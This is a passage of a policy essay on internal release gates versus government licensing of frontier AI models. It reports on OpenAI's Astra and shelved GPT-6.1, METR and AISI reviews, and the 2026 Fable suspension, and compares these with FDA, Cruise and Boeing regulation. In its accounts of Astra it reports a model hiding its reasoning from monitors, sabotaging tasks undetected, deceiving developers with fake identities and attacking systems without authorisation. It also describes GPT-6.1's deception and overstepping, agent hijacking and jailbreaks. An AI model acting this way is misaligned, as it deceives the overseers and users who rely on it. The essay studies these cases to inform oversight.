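The more important revision came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy replaced Anthropic's promise to pause training with narrower conditions for delay. Anthropic thought that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls the earlier promise.

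Whether this is a good reason depends on how much the dangers from different companies' models overlap. Suppose five developers are each about to release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If one developer pauses, it falls to 7.8%, avoiding about $370 million in expected harm. The pause would then be well worth $100 million in lost revenue, even though the other four developers carried on. But if attackers would simply switch to another model, the pause would achieve almost nothing. Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly strong for misuse of abilities that several models share, but weaker for accidents caused by a company's own model, since a rival's release doesn't make Anthropic's model safer.

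Some later revisions only clarified the policy, and Anthropic kept its risk reports and outside reviews. The reports and reviews can expose a weak argument for release, but they do not replace the promise to stop. One condition for delay is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and a company in a close race will seldom have such evidence.

### Astra's delay and release

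OpenAI's handling of Astra in August and September 2026 is good evidence that an internal gate can hold even when it delays a release. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. It said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios reports that it also voluntarily told the White House the release would be late. By acting without proof that Astra was dangerous, OpenAI put the burden of proof on itself, much as a licensing law would.

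According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's two-week training pause had begun earlier, after the Hugging Face intrusion, which the company did not notice for a week. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause was partial. It covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued some smaller-scale training. OpenAI said it needed time to make its monitoring, alignment and security keep up with its models' abilities, and that the work had caused great cost and delay.

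The new monitoring came with a clear rule for when staff should stop. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But OpenAI wrote the rule for its own staff, and no outsider can enforce it.

Anthropic made the opposite decision at the time. It had just published its August risk report, and said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios. Neither company stopped work altogether, and both could have been right because their models and safeguards differed.

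OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. It confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing its doubts. The model and its safeguards did change in ways relevant to the danger, although a sceptic could see this as a short delay with a release date already in mind.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion to see whether a model would attack nearby systems instead of doing its work. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra so it could stop suspicious actions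 automatically. It gave the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to offer them to more defenders.

The refusal rate was a large improvement but not a sufficient safeguard on its own. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten tricks would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also relied on automated filters, extra restrictions on suspicious accounts, and monitoring.

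Part of that monitoring had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Astra escaped detection in some tests where researchers told it to sabotage a task. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That is a reasonable argument for release, but it relies more on the company's tests of how Astra normally behaves.

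On 28 September a report from Britain's AI Security Institute challenged those tests. The institute reported that in simulations Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Astra had created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results may overstate what it would do elsewhere, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

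The institute's findings show that a model can pass its developer's alignment tests and still behave badly in another organisation's. They do not prove that OpenAI released Astra prematurely, because the two organisations used different tests. Customers had been using Astra for more than three weeks when the institute reported. The next day, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's published safety documentation.

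### The model OpenAI did not release

On the day of the British report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI planned to correct these faults in later versions built on the same underlying model.

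OpenAI's decision to stop GPT-6.1 came the day before its developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but thinks no private company should make this decision. He argues that if OpenAI holds back, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have a strong incentive to ignore safety concerns and catch up. The GPT-6.1 case shows that an internal gate can stop a nearly finished product, which the GPT-4o case might have led one to doubt, but we can infer little from it about whether other companies' gates would do the same.

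The commercial incentives were also less one-sided than in the $20 billion example. A business that hires an AI agent does not want one that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so many of the faults in GPT-6.1 would have hurt paying customers. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and avoiding "laziness" when the task gets difficult. A company that cared only about profit would still have to manage that trade-off to sell a useful agent.

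Investors can push towards caution too. OpenAI shelved a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT in March 2026 after employees and investors worried about risks to minors and unhealthy emotional dependence, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*. The product could have damaged OpenAI's reputation among the people it most needs to impress, and internal gates should be more reliable for dangers of that kind than for dangers that fall on strangers. Astra's ability to find software flaws was a harder test because it made the model both more valuable and more dangerous. OpenAI still accepted a delay and limited access.

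### METR's finding on Anthropic's risk report

An internal gate also depends on the company judging its own position accurately. Under Anthropic's policy, AI progress at twice the normal rate would cross the research threshold. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Claude was already writing a large majority of the code added to the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

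METR had already criticised an earlier version of this argument. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that Anthropic's February report overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the research itself. It also warned that staff surveys, one way of measuring this speed-up, are hard to calibrate. Anthropic responded to the review, and METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version of the report.

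In November METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold.

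The two estimates are not directly comparable, because METR measured how fast models were improving by October, whereas Anthropic's August figure estimated how much AI sped up its research. Progress may also have sped up between August and October. METR's finding does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and the company gave METR the internal data it needed to disagree. But the error was in the company's favour, because a lower estimate kept it below a threshold that calls for heavier precautions. Honest people who want to continue a project can easily make that kind of error when the evidence is ambiguous.

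### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are among the few people who can push back before a release. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its summer pause. Several senior people who had worked on safety had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, the cost of replacing such staff gives a company some financial reason to be careful.

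That made it more troubling when OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

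The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company can enforce such a rule for good reasons or selectively. Outsiders cannot judge this case without knowing what the researchers shared and how OpenAI treated similar cases.

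The effect on other employees may be the same whoever is right. A researcher who is unsure which conversations with METR are permitted has a strong reason to say less, and METR may never learn what it missed. OpenAI could reduce that risk by writing down what staff may tell outside evaluators and by letting staff raise concerns with them without a manager's approval.

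## Whether outside reviewers can judge well and in time

Even if OpenAI's researchers could talk freely to METR, METR would still have to tell a dangerous model from a safe one early enough to affect the release. It would need a test that measures the danger, and enough access and staff to run the test properly.

### What reviewers can test

The most widely accepted tests are in cybersecurity, where Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks and records how many they complete. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled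 hacker would need.

Even a good cyber test can give too low a score. Evaluators usually cap the computing power a model can use on each task. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changed which tasks models could solve and how fast they seemed to be improving. A reviewer with a small computing budget may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

Biology tests measure AI models' knowledge well. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

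It is harder to tell whether that knowledge would help a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and newer models may help more. A trial like this addresses a regulator's question more directly than a quiz does, but this one took a summer.

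Reviewers can also measure how hard it is to get around a model's safeguards. Computer Weekly reports that AISI did so for every system it tested, though the time needed rose from minutes to hours. Tests for chemical risks are newer. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark it had made with CAISI.

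There is no accepted test for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. Evaluators have to rely on simulations, which models sometimes detect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it does not detect as tests, but detects 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would need about 600 tests, compared with about 60 if the model detected none.

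In a letter that Britain's prime minister cited on 30 November, AISI said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Automated AI research is difficult to test for a different reason. A reviewer can time a model on a research task, but the important question is how much AI speeds up a whole company, and there is no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare with Anthropic. This is partly why METR and Anthropic could look at much the same company and measure different things. Ziosi and colleagues find a lack of stable scientific consensus across frontier risk management, and note that most existing AI risk standards predate frontier models.

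Weak tests also lead to wrong refusals. If 10 out of 100 models were unacceptably dangerous, a test that flagged 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones would flag eight dangerous models and nine safe ones. More than half the refusals would be mistakes, and two dangerous models would still be approved. A regulator could reasonably refuse a model that fails a cyber test. For loss of control, it would do better for now to require precautions it can inspect, such as monitoring, isolation and a working way to shut the model down.

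### Staff, money and access

CAISI is small for the job Congress is considering giving it. It received $10 million for the 2026 financial year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years, so the think tank IFP puts its funding for the year at $15 million. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out everything in the administration's AI plan. The president's budget request for 2027, which officials prepared before Mythos Preview came out, was $27 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests $67 million to $155 million a year for an expanded centre, and at least as much again to set it up.

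CAISI has problems besides money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and that it still had no permanent head in November. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. CAISI also had only a minor part in the government's delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so even its good work may not affect a decision.

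Britain spends far more. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and in October the government announced another £120 million for it, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. (ABC News says eight times the funding, because it leaves out the loan.)

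CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. These totals are hard to compare because one model can go through several evaluations, so the testers' findings may be a better comparison. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some in secret, since its agreements with developers allow classified testing.

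Those agreements give CAISI good access while they last. NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, says developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. But developers can withdraw, and AISI also depends on their cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release but has no legal power to demand a model. A licensing requirement would fix that, because a developer that refused access could not sell its model.

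Outside testing can also cause accidents. AISI gave models unrestricted internet access during some tests in 2026 and later admitted that it should have supervised them more closely. Nobody was harmed, but AISI halted some of its testing, including further work on Mythos, and tightened its controls, Eastern Eye reports. Every extra organisation that holds a version of a model without safeguards adds risk, so regulators should limit the number of reviewers and inspect their security.

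### A flaw in ChatGPT agent

CAISI has found at least one serious flaw that a developer had missed. In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a customer's behalf, and found two security vulnerabilities. On their own, they seemed useless because of OpenAI's other defences, but CAISI's testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

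The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on any website they had logged in to. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. Around the same time, AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

CAISI's testers had experience in both ordinary software security and AI, and they kept investigating flaws that looked harmless. They did not need the power to block the product, because the repair was easy and OpenAI wanted its customers to be safe. The case is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the repair took six months.

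### Recalls of AI medical devices

Nobody has regulated frontier models long enough to have a track record. But US agencies have been approving AI medical devices, driverless cars and aircraft for years, and some of those approvals went badly.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) looked at 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason, in 109 recalls, was wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

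Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning nobody had published evidence of how well they worked on real patients' data. The FDA often doesn't require such evidence. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This comparison can work for a new surgical clamp, but it works less well for software that reads scans, because two programs with the same purpose can make quite different mistakes.

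The study cannot prove that missing validation caused the recalls. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised devices, or 43%, so validation is often missing from devices that have not been recalled too. Publicly traded companies made about half of the 950 devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investors may have pushed these companies to launch early, or the companies may have sold to more hospitals, where more people could notice a fault.

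The failure here seems to come from what the FDA required. Clearance based only on resemblance to an older product will miss faults that appear only when the device is used on patients. An internal gate would probably have done no better, because each manufacturer had already decided that its device was ready, and any of them could have run a clinical study without being told to. A recall also shows that somebody noticed a fault and acted on it, often by updating the software. The 94% of devices without a recall may include some with errors that doctors have not yet noticed.

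A frontier AI regulator could repeat this mistake if it cleared each new model based on its resemblance to the last one. GPT-6 Astra, for example, differed from its predecessor in ways that mattered greatly for cybersecurity.

### Cruise in California

California's approval process for driverless cars resembles a staged release that the government controls. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. In June 2022 the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles an hour.

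On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. The city had objected, and its fire department had counted 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with emergency work. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

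On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff showed regulators a video the next day but did not mention the dragging. According to a review by a law firm that Cruise hired, a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging in the video, and more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the commission's vote. The DMV said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to fix the software.

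The permit tests cannot fairly be blamed for missing such an unusual sequence of events. The commission's decision to expand the service is easier to criticise, because it had evidence from the fire department and could have kept some of the earlier limits on hours or areas until Cruise dealt with the problems. The DMV did better. It took 22 days to suspend Cruise, partly because Cruise had not told it everything, but Cruise, relying on its own gate, kept the cars on the road throughout that time. This is the clearest of the three cases in which a licence worked better than a company's judgement, because the DMV could withdraw permission.

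General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. Since July 2026, a California law has let police send a manufacturer a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV. Companies must also be able to send their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed, giving it options besides a full suspension.

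Waymo kept its permits and expanded. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for or with Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. If that is roughly right, a ban on all driverless cars after the Cruise crash would have led to more deaths. A regulator that can tell two developers apart avoids that harm, and an AI agency would need evidence about each model to do the same.

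### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had approved the model in 2017. In both crashes, a faulty sensor made a system called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing. American aircraft manufacturers can choose some of their own employees to inspect designs on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA decides which parts of the work to hand over. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general (2020), the FAA at first delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

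Key FAA officials also did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful. Boeing first planned for the system to move the aircraft's horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the system work at low speeds. The officials' understanding of the risk was still based on the earlier version.

In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing inspectors who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. A U.S. House committee obtained the survey for its 2020 report on the aircraft. Critics worry about the same conflict of interest when developers choose and pay their certifiers, but it was stronger at Boeing because the inspectors depended on the company for their whole salary.

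The FAA had another chance to act after the first crash. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months.

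The FAA failed to catch Boeing's mistakes largely because it had handed the checking back to the company, so the case is weak evidence against government approval itself. An entirely internal review would have removed the few outside checks that remained. Aircraft approval has a good record overall. American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major crash, although pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve some of the credit.

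Regulators find it hard to avoid delegating when the manufacturer knows the most about the product. A law passed in 2020 gave the FAA more control over who may inspect on its behalf and made it illegal to pressure those inspectors. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some final safety certificates for new aircraft again, with FAA inspectors doing the work in alternate weeks. AI reviewers could sensibly copy this arrangement, because an agency that rechecked half of an evaluator's work would quickly notice if the evaluator was passing models it would fail itself.

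### The cost of slow approval

Regulators have a reason to be too slow. When they approve a bad product, the victims can be identified and hearings follow, but people who suffer because a good product arrives late often never find out that the delay hurt them.

The best evidence comes from medicines. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines, and review times fell by roughly half over the following years. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates that earlier access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even if faster review caused all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, the paper estimates that this harm was at most about 56,000 years of life, or two-fifths of the lowest estimate of the benefit.

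The FDA gained this speed mainly by hiring people, and drug companies still had to show that their products worked. That is encouraging for CAISI, whose budget is tiny compared with developers' revenue. At its August rate, Anthropic alone would take in IFP's $84 million in less than half a day.

Deadlines can also make reviews less reliable. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers who are short of time review less carefully, and OpenAI's proposed deadline rule would not remove the time pressure.

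How cautious a regulator should be depends on what people lose by waiting. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) argues that for pancreatic cancer the FDA should accept about ten times its usual 2.5% risk of approving a drug that doesn't work, because most patients will die soon without a new treatment. Sexton gives an example from the other extreme, a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years.

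Frontier AI has elements of both. Delay would matter little for a model that writes slightly better emails, but a great deal for one like Ferret. Some defenders had to wait for Mythos Preview even though it didn't need a licence. IFP reports that the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access weeks after the model's release. Giving defenders early access, as Sexton proposes, would avoid most of the harm from delay.

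The time available for a review is also short. President Trump's June order allows a voluntary review of up to 30 days, and Just Security notes that an earlier draft allowed 90. AISI reported its worrying results on Astra 25 days after OpenAI released the model. If AISI had done that work in the 25 days before the launch, a 30-day review would have been just long enough. But OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 about a month after Astra, so the same reviewers would have had to start on the next model almost immediately.

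Reviewers could save time by starting while the developer is still training the model, as METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to do. They could study the company's monitoring and security months ahead and write tests for the abilities they expect the model to have. They would still have to repeat the most important tests on the finished version, because the last stages of training can change how a model behaves. The FAA's experience with MCAS shows the danger of relying on a review of an early design.

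## Whether a power to block releases would be used fairly

An agency with expert staff and plenty of time could still favour some companies and punish others. The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but over a few weeks in the summer of 2026 its government forced two models off the market and approved the first customers of a third. These actions are the best evidence so far of how American officials might use a power to block releases.

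### The June order and the export controls

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but Trump wanted something lighter. He cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the draft, and PBS quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that Sacks helped persuade him to wait, then dropped his opposition when a new draft shortened the review period.

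The order gave agencies 60 days to create classified cyber tests, set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and write a voluntary framework for developers. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit discussed below, summarises the terms. A developer would ask the government whether a model was covered, give officials up to 30 days of exclusive access, and then let "trusted partners" use the model early. The order disclaimed mandatory licensing.

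Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Like their 5.2 successors, they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public, and Mythos was for a small group of partners. Freifeld reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give either model to any foreign national without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check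 users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Allied governments that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems lost access overnight when the US government made Anthropic disable it for them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a presidential memorandum had said a week earlier that no company should be able to disable an AI system the US military depended on.

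### What the government feared and what Anthropic answered

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. He did not say what those services might do with them. Officials gave a more specific reason only verbally, telling Anthropic they believed somebody had found a jailbreak for Fable.

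Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable past its filters and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI was the body that made such assessments.

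Anthropic answered on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Before the launch, testers including the US government and Britain's AISI had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic thought no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over them would stop almost all new releases. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

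More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter that weekend. The company's tests then supported its first claim. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration attack. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

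### The return of the models

The government restored access to the models in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations in the United States. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again worldwide the next day.

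Fable returned with one technical change, a new filter that Anthropic had trained. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to models and safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. DW reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks as one of his reasons for lifting the controls.

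On the public evidence, the government delayed a sound release. Anthropic and outside testers had looked hard for serious jailbreaks before the launch, and the jailbreak that prompted the order got Fable to do work that older models already did. A Chinese intelligence service did not need Fable for that work if a Chinese model could do it.

But nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The company says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has not said so itself. Kessler did not tell Congress what the government's assessment had found. If CAISI did think highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to see what in its work could have justified the order. Lutnick may have had undisclosed intelligence, or he may have acted on the Amazon report before anyone had checked it properly.

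A short suspension can be reasonable even when the evidence of danger is weak. Suppose the harm Fable would do if it were dangerous equals the loss from withholding it for a year if it were safe. By the rule in the first section, officials should ban it for a year only if they think the chance of danger is above 50%. The loss from an eighteen-day suspension is about a twentieth as large, which lowers the threshold to about 5%. But if attackers could do 95% of the same harm with other models, the harm Fable adds also falls to a twentieth, and the threshold returns to 50%. A couple of days spent testing the Amazon technique on other models might therefore have shown whether the suspension was justified. The government could also have asked Anthropic to block the technique while Fable stayed online, since the eventual remedy was a filter.

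### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

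OpenAI cooperated, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. The company had rated the model below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

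The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began. It did not announce what it had learned in that time, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay prevented anything.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official also denied that the government approves releases, but that officials had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

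The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. That seems right. OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but its executives had just seen a competitor lose two products in 90 minutes.

### The framework nobody can read

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was finished but would not say what was in it. The order had classified the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework. The official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework.

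Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the framework, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July for companies and agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. Semafor reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then asked the White House to publish the framework.

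The government replied on 30 October that it would release none of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners may use a model before its release. The government was therefore still approving early users more than two months after it cleared GPT-5.6.

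The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security, which applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with what a White House official said in August, when he or she described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have been imprecise.

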